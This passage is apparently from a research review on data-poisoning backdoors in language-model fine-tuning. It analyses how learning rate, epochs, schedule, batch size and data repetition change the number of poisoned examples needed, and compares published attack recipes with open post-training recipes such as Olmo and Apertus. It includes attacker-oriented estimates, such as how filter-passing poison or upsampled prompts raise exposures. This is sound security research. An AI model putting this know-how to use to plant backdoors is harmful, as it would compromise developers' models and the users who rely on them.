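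Suppose the learning rate falls linearly from its peak to zero over the run. During the first two epochs of a ten-epoch run, it averages 90% of the peak and falls to 80%. In a separate two-epoch run with the same peak, it averages 50% and falls to zero. Both models have seen every example twice, but the checkpoint from the ten-epoch run has 1.8 times the summed learning rate. With a cosine schedule, which stays near the peak for longer, the ratio is about 1.9.

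This could bias a checkpoint's results in either direction. The larger sum lets the poison change the weights more, so the checkpoint may overstate how well the attack would work in a short run. But training often ends with small steps that let the weights settle, and a checkpoint taken before those steps may understate both the attack's success and the model's ordinary performance.

Liu and colleagues' results allow a rare comparison between a checkpoint from a longer run and a model trained separately for the same number of epochs. All three of their epoch figures come from one six-epoch run. The four-epoch checkpoint from that run reached 97.2% on triggered prompts, while their standard model, trained separately for four epochs, reached 99.6% with nearly the same sampling settings. The 2.4-point gap is more than half of the 4-point gain between the second and fourth epochs. It is also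 much larger than the standard model's standard deviation over three random seeds, which was 0.20 points. The learning-rate schedule may be responsible, but the two runs also used different number formats, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

Wan's two-epoch figure also comes from partway through a longer run. If the learning rate was constant, a separate two-epoch run would have given the same result apart from chance. If it was falling, the 21.4% was measured on a model that had taken larger steps than it would have in a separate two-epoch run, and the effect of stopping early could be larger or smaller than it appears from these figures.

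Checkpoints from one run also share a random seed and data order. An unlucky start affects every later point on the curve, so a smooth curve doesn't show that another run would look the same. This matters most with 5 or 10 poisoned examples, where a few updates can account for much of the poison's effect.

### Recipes in published attacks

Epoch counts vary widely across attack papers, and so does the number of exposures to poisoned examples. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (Shu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) trains for three epochs on 52,000 instructions, with up to 5,200 candidates for poisoning. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) trains for 50 epochs on a benchmark with 100 to 200 clean examples and two to five poisoned ones. The table gives a typical or largest run from each of nine works, with exposures calculated from the other columns.

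| Work | Examples | Poisoned | Epochs | Peak learning rate | Exposures to poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | about 5,000 | 100 | 10 | 10⁻⁵ | 1,000 |
| Shu and colleagues | 52,000 | up to 5,200 | 3 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | up to 15,600 |
| Li and colleagues | 800 | 400 | 5 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ (LoRA) | 2,000 |
| Wang and colleagues | 10,000 | 5 or 10 | 10 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 50 or 100 |
| Souly and colleagues | 1,000 | 100 | 1 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 100 |
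| Chaudhari and colleagues | 1,000 | 10 | 3 | as in s1K | 30 |
| Liu and colleagues | about 36,400 | 364 | 4 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ (LoRA) | 1,456 |
| Sun and colleagues | 1,010 | 10 | 6 | 10⁻⁴ (LoRA), 10⁻⁵ (full) | 60 |
| *Pick Your Poison* | 204 | 4 | 50 | 10⁻⁴ (LoRA) | 200 |

Among these three recipes, those with more epochs make fewer updates. *Pick Your Poison* puts the whole dataset into every batch, so its 50 epochs are only 50 updates. Shu and colleagues' three epochs come to about 1,220 updates with batches of 128. Li and colleagues' five epochs come to about 500 updates on a single GPU, at twice the peak learning rate of *Pick Your Poison*.

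Missing details make such comparisons harder. Wang and colleagues point out that earlier attacks on code models mostly varied the poison rate and kept everything else fixed, and that several of the papers omitted the batch size. Readers need the batch size to calculate the number of updates.

Shu and colleagues copied their training recipe from Alpaca's published configuration, Chaudhari and colleagues took most of theirs from s1K, and Wang and colleagues started from the code released with CodeT5+. So training for several epochs on a small dataset was normal practice for people who had no interest in poisoning, at least in open projects of this size. However, Wang and colleagues chose their batch size of one partly because it gave the strongest attacks.

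Other experimenters chose the training length to make sure the backdoor worked. Sun and colleagues picked six epochs to let the poison take full effect. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026), which is about removing backdoors, reports training the poisoned models for three epochs at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, in runs configured so that attack success exceeded 95%. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) used four epochs at 3 × 10⁻⁵ to plant backdoors in Qwen3-8B, with one poisoned example for every benign one. These choices are reasonable in a study of removal, which needs a working backdoor to start with. But when experimenters configure training to reach a high success rate, that rate isn't evidence of how easily the backdoor would form under different training settings.

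One-epoch runs are rare. The only one in the table is by Souly and colleagues, although Clarke and colleagues' run on a million number lists also used a single pass. Wang and colleagues' first-epoch results are less direct evidence because the recipe was for ten epochs. Souly and colleagues did not compare one epoch with several, so their experiment doesn't show how attack success changes with the number of epochs. Their Llama model reached 96% attack success after 32 updates and 100 exposures to poison. Wan's model had twice as many exposures after two epochs, but the attack succeeded on 21.4% of its test texts. Souly and colleagues used a larger and newer model, a learning rate five times as high and a different planted behaviour, and together these differences outweighed the extra pass.

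## How does the learning rate change the number of poisoned examples needed?

Souly and colleagues also varied the learning rate alone, fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 examples at several constant rates, with five runs per setting. The attack could reach a high success rate across a range of learning rates, but it needed more poisoned examples at lower ones. Within that range, lowering the learning rate shifted the curve of attack success against number of poisoned examples to the right, as the threshold claim predicts, without flattening it.

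Souly and colleagues measured this shift in a second sweep, using OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, to switch from English to German after the trigger. Each run made one pass over 1,000 questions and answers with a batch size of one, so every poisoned example produced exactly one update. The service lets users set a multiplier on the learning rate. Souly and colleagues varied this multiplier from 1 to 16 and the number of poisoned examples from 0 to 180 in steps of ten. Attack success passed 80% at 20 poisoned examples with a multiplier of 16, and at 90 with a multiplier of 1.

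If success depended only on the learning rate times the number of poisoned examples, as the one-step formula implies when gradients stay constant, a rate 16 times lower would have raised the threshold from 20 to 320. That is more than the largest number they tried. The actual rise was 4.5-fold, and a power law through the two points gives

threshold ∝ (learning rate)^(−0.54)

which is close to an inverse square root. The steps of ten make this imprecise. The true threshold could be anywhere between 10 and 20 at the high rate and between 80 and 90 at the low one, so the rise could be as small as fourfold or as large as ninefold. Even ninefold is well short of 16.

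Adding poisoned examples helped this attack more than raising the learning rate by the same factor. One possible reason is that the model needs a minimum number of separate updates on poison, however large each one is, as Souly and colleagues suspected from their densely poisoned batches. Another is that 90 different examples show the trigger in more contexts than 20 do. The sweep can't separate these explanations. We can also learn little from the sweep about absolute rates, because OpenAI has not published the service's fine-tuning method, learning rate or schedule, and a multiplier of 16 might be extreme or fairly ordinary.

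If the same power law held elsewhere, cutting the learning rate tenfold would raise the threshold about 3.5-fold. An attacker who can place 50 to 500 examples, as Wan and colleagues assume, could often absorb that. Raising the threshold from 100 to 10,000 would take a rate about 5,000 times lower, at which the model would probably learn almost nothing from its clean data either. Two points can't support an extrapolation that long, but they do suggest that a moderately lower learning rate is a weak defence. (Wan and colleagues' tenfold cut weakened their attack but kept the number of poisoned examples at 100, so it doesn't show how many more would have made up for it.)

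### Schedule and position

Souly and colleagues also compared three placements of the poisoned examples within Llama's training run, using both a constant learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and one that decayed linearly from that value.

| Position of the poison | Constant rate | Linear decay |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | Succeeds | Succeeds, with similar numbers |
| All at the end | Succeeds with about 100 or more | Largely fails |
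| All at the start | Mostly fails | Mostly fails |

Poison at the start of training mostly fails because the clean training that follows gradually removes the backdoor. When the learning rate decays, poison at the end also fails, which Souly and colleagues attribute to the small learning rate there. They paired each poisoned example with a harmful request that the model refuses, so 100 poisoned examples make a block of 200, or the last 2% of a run of 10,000 examples. If the rate falls to zero, it averages roughly 1% of its peak over that block, or 5 × 10⁻⁷. Evenly spread poison gets about half the peak rate on average. By the power law from GPT-3.5-turbo, which may not carry over to Llama, halving the rate would raise the number of poisoned examples needed about 1.5-fold, a change that would be hard to see on a graph. A hundredfold cut would raise it about 12-fold, so an attack with 100 examples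 would fail.

*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) reports the same reversal with harmless data, so the effect isn't peculiar to backdoors. The experiments continued the pretraining of small language models on web text plus a fixed amount of mathematical text, and varied when the mathematical text appeared. With a constant learning rate, the model was best at mathematics when all the mathematical text came last. When the rate decayed throughout, mixing that text in earlier worked better, because the model learned less from data that arrived late, when the steps were small. The best results came from keeping the rate high after the mathematical text was introduced and lowering it only near the end.

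An attacker who can't control the order of the data would usually get a roughly even spread of poison, which Souly and colleagues also consider the most plausible case. The exception is when a developer trains on different sources in stages. Poison in a source saved for the end of a decaying learning rate schedule would have much less effect than the same poison mixed through the run.

The effect of a given peak learning rate also depends on the schedule. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) compared constant rates with cosine decay when training adapters on Qwen3-8B. At 10⁻⁴ the constant rate gave a slightly lower validation loss, and at 10⁻³ cosine decay did. At 3 × 10⁻³ the constant runs became unstable and finished far worse than their best checkpoints. Two poisoning papers may therefore report the same peak rate for quite different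 training recipes.

### Twenty examples at the start, but not at the end

Souly and colleagues found that, at a constant learning rate, 20 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor when they came at the start of fine-tuning but not when they came at the end. This is surprising because early poison has to survive all the clean training that follows, and the result has no good explanation yet. They conclude that clean training makes a backdoor harder to plant with 20 examples, without fully removing one that is already there. As support, they report that planting a backdoor late took fewer poisoned examples after a run of 1,000 examples than after one of 10,000. They suggest that clean fine-tuning somehow moves the weights to a place from which the backdoor is harder to learn, and call this a path dependence.

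Packing can't be the reason, because 20 poisoned examples and their 20 paired refusals fill one batch of 32 and part of another, so the model gets only a couple of updates on poison whether it comes at the start or the end. The optimiser might contribute. Adam's first update moves nearly every weight by the full learning rate regardless of gradient size, and later updates blend each new gradient with earlier ones. That would favour poison in the first batches, though it doesn't obviously explain why ten times as much clean data makes late poisoning harder. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation. The result is also slightly at odds with the general failure of early poison, and Souly and colleagues tried fewer poison counts at the start and end positions than for evenly spread poison.

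Their pretraining runs on pure poison show no such effect. At the same low learning rate, the attack was strong within four batches whether Pythia started from a checkpoint about a quarter of the way, halfway or almost all the way through pretraining. At each checkpoint's original rate, which was higher earlier in pretraining, the attack took about the same number of batches, and the earliest checkpoint gave noisier results. But four batches hold 4,096 poisoned texts, so this test was too coarse to detect a difference like the one found with 20 texts.

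### Between too low and too high

Very high or very low learning rates do more than change the number of poisoned examples needed. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* includes sweeps on Qwen3-8B as an agent with tools for files, email and payments. The researchers combined triggers, such as a request written in French or a system prompt that places the user in the city of Miaoli, with harmful actions, such as sending a private file to an attacker. The four-epoch runs used a batch size of two and a cosine schedule. The checkpoint numbers imply between 1,700 and 2,000 training examples, which means the model saw poisoned examples at least 3,400 times.

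The table gives results for three backdoors trained with rank-16 adapters. Each cell shows attack success, then usefulness, which is the share of 26 ordinary tasks that the agent completed without the trigger. Before fine-tuning, the model completed 50% to 69% of such tasks, depending on the type.

| Learning rate | French request, adds a calendar event | IP address range, leaks a file | Miaoli, leaks a file |
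|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 100% / 65% | 35% / 77% | 100% / 81% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 100% / 4% | 100% / 27% | 100% / 73% |
| 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 100% / 0% | 100% / 4% | 100% / 0% |
| 10⁻³ | 100% / 8% | 50% / 8% | 100% / 8% |
| 3 × 10⁻³ | 69% / 0% | 32% / 4% | 88% / 12% |

Attack success with the French trigger is 100% at both 3 × 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³, and only the second figure shows that the agent trained at the higher rate was broken. A user would quickly notice a broken agent, so the 100% at 10⁻³ is little evidence of how well a realistic attack would work. With the IP trigger, no learning rate in the table produced both a reliable backdoor and a fully useful agent. At 10⁻³, the agent also leaked the file on 43% of inputs without the trigger, so this was not much of a backdoor.

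Learning rates can also be too low for poisoning to work. In the wider sweep of seven backdoors, two had 0% attack success with adapters at 3 × 10⁻⁶, and all seven had 0% with full fine-tuning at 10⁻⁶. With full fine-tuning, attack success was close to its maximum by 10⁻⁵. The sweep measured attack success at a fixed number of poisoned examples, not the number needed, which can make the effect of learning rate look much sharper than the square-root relation in GPT-3.5-turbo. Attack success often rises steeply once the number of examples passes a threshold, so a modest shift in that threshold can turn success into failure. The failures at 10⁻⁶ might mean that no number of poisoned examples would work at that rate, or only that about 900 were too few.

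Usefulness sometimes fell and then recovered as the learning rate rose. In full fine-tuning, the agent with the French trigger completed 77% of ordinary tasks at 10⁻⁵, 4% at 3 × 10⁻⁵ and 38% at 10⁻⁴. The agent with the IP trigger completed 62%, 0% and 62%. The researchers ran each setting once and can't rule out training instability. Their default for the rest of the study was 3 × 10⁻⁵, but they note that 10⁻⁵ would have been better for four of the seven backdoors. They suspect that more varied training tasks would have widened the range of usable rates.

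### Why adapter rates look so high

They used 3 × 10⁻⁵ as the default for both adapters and full fine-tuning, but the same rate does not train both equally strongly. John Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines swept the learning rate for 14 Llama and Qwen models in their 2025 article *LoRA Without Regret*, and found that the best rate for LoRA was consistently about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning.

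Part of the reason is the structure of the LoRA adapter, which adds (α/r)·BA to the frozen weights, where B and A are thin matrices, r is the rank and α is a scaling constant. Training usually starts with B at zero, so changes to A have almost no effect on the model's output at first and matter more as B grows. The effective learning rate therefore rises during the run even if the nominal rate is constant, so short runs need a higher nominal rate. Schulman and colleagues put the best ratio of LoRA's learning rate to that of full fine-tuning at around 15 for runs under about 100 updates. They have no adequate theory for the ratio of ten. Their attempt to derive it predicts the model's width divided by 2α, which would be 64 for a width of 4,096 and their α of 32.

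O'Neill and colleagues found a larger ratio, about 33, between the best learning rates for LoRA and full fine-tuning. Across models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, one epoch on 5,000 examples worked best at about 10⁻³ with LoRA and about 3 × 10⁻⁵ with full fine-tuning. Their runs were fairly short, which would raise the ratio, and the loss changes so little near the best rate that the ratio is hard to estimate precisely. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) finds that the best LoRA rate also depends on how the adapter is initialised and scaled, and sometimes on its rank. In one configuration, the best rate scales with model width as it does in full fine-tuning, so a rate tuned for one method may transfer to the other.

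Many of the adapter rates in poisoning papers look less extreme when converted to their full fine-tuning equivalents. The papers by Li, Liu and Lelle all used 2 × 10⁻⁴, which corresponds to between 6 × 10⁻⁶ and 2 × 10⁻⁵ in full fine-tuning. Sun and colleagues found that their attack worked far better with LoRA at 10⁻⁴ than with full fine-tuning at 10⁻⁵. By Schulman's ratio, those two rates were about equally strong. By O'Neill's figures, the LoRA rate was a tenth of the best rate for LoRA, and the full fine-tuning rate was a third of the best rate for full fine-tuning, so LoRA learned the backdoor better despite its relatively lower rate. The difference in nominal rate is therefore a less likely explanation for the gap, although the best rate for learning a clean task may not be the best for learning a rare trigger.

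No single conversion is reliable, however. Some of the Qwen3-8B agents stopped working at an adapter rate of 10⁻⁴, a tenth of O'Neill's best value. These agents trained for at least 3,400 updates on a narrow set of repeated tasks, while O'Neill's runs took at most about 625. O'Neill and colleagues also chose their rates by validation loss on the task being trained, which doesn't measure what the model forgets.

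### Capability loss as a warning sign

An aggressive combination of learning rate and batch size can damage a model's older abilities even when the model scores well on the training task. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to use software tools with various combinations of the two. One combination with a lower rate and smaller batches scored only 1 point lower on tool use than the most aggressive combination, but 9 points higher on a set of older abilities. The damage began early in training, so fewer epochs would not have prevented it. Neither the training loss nor the distance the weights had moved distinguished the damaging runs from the others.

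Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, found the same pattern when they compared models at equal fine-tuning loss. In four one-billion-parameter models, higher learning rates left the models with weaker general abilities and internal representations further from the original ones. They also found that within a single update, the change in representations grows roughly in proportion to the learning rate, while the improvement in loss grows more slowly. Many small steps therefore reach the same loss with less change to the representations. Neither study used poisoned data, so they don't show whether the extra change at higher rates makes a backdoor easier to plant.

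Souly and colleagues' capability check on Llama shows the kind of capability loss that might raise suspicion. They compared the poisoned model that had reached 96% attack success with one trained on 1,000 examples without poison, using benchmarks of 100 questions each. ARC consists of school science questions, PIQA tests everyday physical reasoning, and XSTest contains harmless requests that look harmful.

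| | Original model | Fine-tuned without poison | Fine-tuned with poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy, correct | 95% | 50% | 75% |
| ARC-Challenge, correct | 84% | 41% | 54% |
| PIQA, correct | 76% | 58% | 69% |
| XSTest, refused | 6% | 29% | 39% |

The poison can't be the main cause, since the model trained without it lost more on all three knowledge benchmarks. Souly and colleagues attribute part of the loss to answer format, because the fine-tuning data contained only free-form answers and the model afterwards had trouble replying with the letter of its chosen option. For example, it would explain the answer instead, or discuss why other letters were wrong. They think the poisoned model may have kept more of its ability because its training data were more varied, and they expect better harmless data to prevent the loss.

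Joshi and colleagues' findings make the format explanation more plausible. In their runs, scores fell mostly on tests where the model had to write an answer, and stayed comparatively stable on fixed-option tests. Souly's benchmarks had fixed options, but the model had to write out its choice, so a change of style could lower its score without any loss of knowledge. The Qwen3-8B agents had a similar problem. A model trained only on benign examples completed none of its 26 everyday tasks, because it never marked the end of its reasoning and the software failed to find its tool calls.

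The training recipe could still have caused a format failure. Joshi and colleagues found that higher learning rates made written answers worse, so a lower rate might have preserved the format too. Souly's rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ was less than twice the best full fine-tuning rate in O'Neill's sweep, assuming that the Llama runs trained all the weights, and the run lasted only 32 updates. Those settings are hardly extreme, although holding the rate constant made the training stronger than a decaying rate with the same peak would have. It would make sense to repeat the benchmarks on the runs at lower rates, where the attack still worked with more poisoned examples. If those models kept both the backdoor and their original scores, then planting the backdoor doesn't have to reduce capability.

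## How many epochs and what learning rates do large post-training runs use?

A poisoning experiment that uses ten epochs and a fairly high learning rate would be a poor guide to real attacks if large post-training runs used one epoch and a low learning rate. Few developers publish enough to check this. The Allen Institute for AI, a US non-profit that develops the Olmo models, and the Swiss AI Initiative, which develops Apertus, both release their training data and code along with the weights.

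The supervised fine-tuning figures below come from three developer reports, *Olmo 3* (2025), *Apertus* (2025) and *Apertus 1.5* (2026), and from *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a study that documents each training stage of OLMo 2 1B. The Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the Instruct model answers directly. Dashes mark details missing from the recipes.

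| Model | Examples | Epochs | Peak learning rate | Schedule | Batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 861,812 | 2 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | linear decay to zero | 128 examples |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 2.27 million | 2 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | – | 1 million tokens |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | 2.25 million | 2 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ (two runs, weights averaged) | – | 4 million tokens |
| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | 2.15 million | 2 | 8 × 10⁻⁵ | – | 1 million tokens |
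| Apertus 8B | 4.18 million | – | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | linear decay | 512 examples |
| Apertus 70B | 4.18 million | – | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | linear decay | 1,024 examples |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 3.7 million texts, plus images and speech | – | 6 × 10⁻⁵ | constant | 256 sequences |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | 3.7 million texts, plus images and speech | – | 10⁻⁵ | constant | 1,024 sequences |

*Apertus 1.5* reports the length of the 8B run in tokens (about 159 billion), not epochs, but the number of epochs can be estimated. Images account for roughly 145 billion of those tokens, and the image pool holds 143 billion, so the run made about one pass over the images. Text made up 13.6% of the sequences, which means somewhat under two passes over the text if each sequence holds one example.

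Preference training is usually shorter. Most of these models are trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. In the online version, the model being trained generates the answers and a second model judges them.

| Model | Pairs or prompts | Epochs | Peak learning rate | Batch size |
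|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 371,767 | 1 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 128 |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 150,000 | 1 | 8 × 10⁻⁸ | 128 |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | 200,000 | 1 | 7 × 10⁻⁸ | 128 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | 260,000 | 1 | 10⁻⁶ | 128 |
| Apertus 1.5 70B, fixed pairs | 245,898 | 1 | 10⁻⁶ | 128 |
| Apertus 1.5 70B, online | 242,688 | 1 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 512 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B, online | 242,688 | 1 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 256 |

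All seven runs warm up the learning rate over the first 10% of training and then lower it linearly. The first Apertus models used a different preference method, with peak rates of 5 × 10⁻⁷ for the 8B model and 10⁻⁷ for the 70B. Preference training uses a different loss from supervised fine-tuning, so its low rates do not by themselves mean that it changes the model less.

Large post-training runs do make one to three passes over their data, at least within a single stage of an open run. Two epochs of supervised fine-tuning and one of DPO is now a fairly standard recipe. *WildTrace* (2026), which studies how to detect training data in realistic post-training, retrained Olmo 3 7B that way. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) used the same epoch counts for its own models, with around 1.9 million examples per pass in the supervised stage. Three epochs were more common a little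 earlier, and the first *OLMo* (2024) made three passes in both stages. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues, 2026) lists two to three epochs for DeepSeek-R1 and only "multiple epochs" for Llama 3.

These recipes are not independent, because *WildTrace* copies Olmo 3 and Apertus 1.5 takes its preference prompts from an Olmo dataset. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have not published the number of examples, epochs or updates in their supervised fine-tuning, or the learning rate. Developers who release weights don't necessarily publish these details either. *Apertus* classes Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's Llama models as open-weight but not fully open, because their developers release the weights without all of the data or code. A laboratory with far more data might train for fewer epochs than these open projects, or it might train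 repeatedly on a small set of examples it considers especially good.

### Are the learning rates in attack papers unusually high?

Peak rates for supervised fine-tuning in the table run from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴, a fiftyfold range. From one version of Apertus to the next, the rate for the 8B model increased twelvefold and the schedule changed from linear decay to constant. The suitable rate also depends on the base model. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that OLMo 2 needed significantly higher rates than an earlier recipe used for Llama 3.1. Attack papers therefore can't be judged against a single realistic learning rate, and the rates that attackers used for full fine-tuning, mostly between 10⁻⁵ and 5 × 10⁻⁵, are well inside the table's range.

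That comparison ignores batch size. Larger batches average out more noise, so developers usually pair them with higher rates. *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026), about a model that transcribes scanned pages, describes scaling the rate with the square root of the batch size. A rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ that had worked with batches of 16 became 10⁻⁵ with batches of 64. The same rule gives a rough way to compare attack recipes with large runs. A batch of a million tokens in Olmo 3 Instruct's training holds roughly 600 to 1,300 examples, depending on whether the published token total counts one epoch or both. Scaled down to a batch of 32, its rate of 8 × 10⁻⁵ becomes about 1.3 to 1.8 × 10⁻⁵. Souly and colleagues trained Llama at 5 × 10⁻⁵ with batches of 32, roughly three or four times the scaled Olmo rate. A rate four times lower would about double the number of poisoned examples needed, according to the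 power law from their GPT-3.5-turbo sweep. Shu and colleagues' rate comes out slightly below the scaled Olmo rate.

Wang and colleagues used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ with a batch size of one. This rate is harder to compare with those used in large runs, because the square-root rule is unlikely to hold over so large a change in batch size. Kopiczko and colleagues also used a batch size of one, with learning rates of 2 × 10⁻⁵ for two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters and 3 × 10⁻⁵ for one with 4 billion. Wang's models were much smaller and may have tolerated a higher rate.

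### How "one epoch" can hide repetition

An epoch count covers one dataset in one training stage, and a model can train on the same material many more times than the count suggests. One reason is upsampling, which means including some material in the dataset several times. Olmo 3 Think's dataset repeats many mathematics and coding prompts up to 16 times, each time with a different worked answer. In two epochs, the model then trains on a prompt up to 32 times, but on each answer only twice.

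How much an attacker gains from this repetition depends on whether they can get the planted behaviour into the answers. Olmo's developers generated most of the reasoning answers with other models and kept only those that passed various checks. An attacker who put a trigger in one of the upsampled prompts would get it repeated up to 16 times, but an ordinary model would write the answers, which would probably lack the planted behaviour. To use the repetition, the attacker would have to influence the model that writes the answers, or choose a prompt that leads it to produce the planted behaviour.

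Later stages also reuse data from earlier ones. Supervised fine-tuning of Olmo 3 Instruct starts from the Think model after its supervised fine-tuning, rather than from the pretrained model, because this gave better results. About 99,000 science examples appear in both datasets, with the reasoning removed for the second, so the model sees these answers twice with reasoning and twice without. About 26,000 prompts from the same source return in preference training with newly written answers. The model therefore sees those prompts a fifth time, although each stage makes only one or two passes over its data.

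*Apertus 1.5* reuses data in a similar way. Some of its supervised fine-tuning data already appear in the cooldown, the last part of the main pretraining run, when the learning rate falls and the data are of higher quality. After the main supervised stage, the developers trained the model again on very long inputs, because the main stage had damaged its ability to find information in them. They mixed in short texts from the main stage, which for the 8B model meant 1.1 million of the 3.7 million, or about 30%. They kept the main stage's full learning rate, so a poisoned example among those texts would get another pass at that rate.

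The same developers also tested more of this repetition. Adding a small share of instruction data to the cooldown improved mathematics, coding and instruction following. Repeating that share five times improved benchmark scores again but made the model's safety behaviour worse, which the developers attributed to overfitting on the small sets of refusals. A developer who looked only at general benchmarks would have chosen the repeated version. This is one of the few observations from a large run of how repetition affects a rare behaviour. It shows that extra passes can have an outsized effect on what a model learns from a small part of its data, though the refusals were ordinary safety data, so it doesn't show how repetition would affect a trigger.

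Reinforcement learning often makes more passes over its prompts than either of the earlier stages. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* lists 2,604 steps of 48 prompts for each of OLMo 2 1B's two reinforcement learning stages, which is about four passes over the 29,689 prompts in the first stage and about 17 over the 7,499 in the second. For Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, a version of Olmo 3, the developers extended reinforcement learning from 750 steps to 2,300, or from just under one pass to almost three. They stopped because they ran out of computing power, while the model was still improving. The model writes new answers on each pass, so repeating a prompt does not repeatedly expose it to a fixed answer. An attacker who wanted to use these passes would have to make the reward favour the planted behaviour.

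Near-duplicates are the hardest kind of repetition to count. Removing exact copies leaves paraphrases, translations and examples built from the same template. Around 250,000 of Apertus 1.5's text examples refer to the model's identity, mostly through the system prompt, so two passes over the text would show the model closely similar material around half a million times. A poisoner who writes 250 variations on one sentence gets the same kind of repetition without extra epochs.

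### An argument for many epochs

Developers may also have good reason to train for more epochs than they do now. Kopiczko and colleagues compared training on many examples with repeating fewer examples more often, keeping the total at 51,200 updates. They used a batch size of one, so each visit to an example produced one update. The runs ranged from one epoch on 51,200 examples to 256 epochs on 200 examples.

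The examples were worked solutions from Olmo 3's fine-tuning data, each up to 10,000 tokens long, and the smaller datasets were subsets of the larger ones. The models were Olmo3-7B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, before any post-training. Each combination of dataset size and epoch count was a separate run with its own warm-up and cosine schedule, which avoids the problems of inferring epoch effects from checkpoints. Kopiczko and colleagues used the learning rate that worked best for one epoch in every run, so any resulting bias should favour the one-epoch runs.

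Each score below is an average over two years of AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Training token accuracy is the share of tokens in a sample of the training answers that the model predicts correctly. A model that reaches 100% has memorised those answers.

| Epochs | Distinct examples | Olmo3-7B score | Olmo3-7B training token accuracy | Qwen3-8B score | Qwen3-4B score |
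|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% | 75.7% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| 2 | 25,600 | 22.6% | 78.8% | 18.9% | 16.2% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6% | 84.1% | 25.4% | 21.8% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5% | 92.2% | 33.4% | 29.1% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5% | 98.0% | 37.6% | 25.7% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% | 100.0% | 36.2% | 22.9% |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4% | 100.0% | 30.4% | 12.4% |

Training Olmo3-7B for sixteen epochs on 3,200 examples gave more than double the score of one epoch on 51,200. The gains ended around when the model had memorised its training answers, and both Qwen models then got worse. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest using training token accuracy to decide when to stop training.

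Olmo3-7B's scores on new problems kept improving up to about sixteen epochs, even though its loss on held-out answers rose throughout, which is normally a sign of overfitting. Up to that point, the model was therefore not overtrained in the sense that matters for poisoning experiments. Models that trained repeatedly on 200 examples also forgot less general knowledge, as measured by MMLU, a broad test of school and university subjects, than models that made one pass over larger datasets with the same number of updates.

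Much of the improvement came from learning to finish answers. Olmo3-7B finished 31% of its GPQA answers within the 30,000-token limit after one epoch and 99% after sixteen. Of the finished answers, 43% were correct after one epoch, 46% after four and 41% after sixteen. Repetition may have taught the model only to stop writing. Its reasoning may also have improved, because the questions it finished after one epoch were probably easier than those it finished after sixteen.

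The benefit did not depend on the solutions being correct. In a separate comparison on mathematics problems, with 6,400 updates, Kopiczko and colleagues trained Olmo3-7B only on solutions with wrong final answers. After sixteen epochs it scored 40.0% on AIME 2024, against 37.3% for a model trained on correct solutions, and 29.3% against 23.4% on GPQA. They think the wrong solutions may have come from harder problems, which would make them useful to learn from. So, at least in this kind of training, a developer can't rely on falling benchmark scores to reveal bad data.

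These results do not show that large runs should shrink their datasets. Olmo 3 Think 7B, after two epochs on 2.27 million examples, scored 69.6% on AIME 2024, compared with 42.3% for the sixteen-epoch model. The production run processed almost 90 times as many examples, counting repeats. It also used much larger batches, and nobody has shown that the advantage of repetition holds at that scale. Long reasoning answers may also be a special case, because the model has to learn to end a text thousands of tokens long.

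The data also contained no poison. If developers adopted the recipe anyway, its effect on an attack would depend on how they chose the small dataset. Suppose an attacker has poisoned 50 of the 51,200 examples. One pass over the full set gives 50 exposures. A random sample of 3,200 would contain about three poisoned examples, so sixteen passes would also give about 50 exposures, but to a much less varied set of examples. If the full set had only 5 poisoned examples, the sample would miss all of them 72% of the time. Random selection therefore doesn't help the attacker much. But if the poison looked like good data and all 50 examples got through a quality filter, sixteen passes would give 800 exposures, at a poison rate of 1.6%.

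It is unclear whether those exposures would keep strengthening a backdoor through sixteen epochs. In Clarke and colleagues' runs with clean data, repeated examples worked nearly as well as new ones, but the backdoor in one of Wang's models faded after the fourth epoch. Stopping early to prevent the model from learning a trigger would also sacrifice much of its reasoning ability, as in Chaudhari and colleagues' experiment.

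### Small custom fine-tunes

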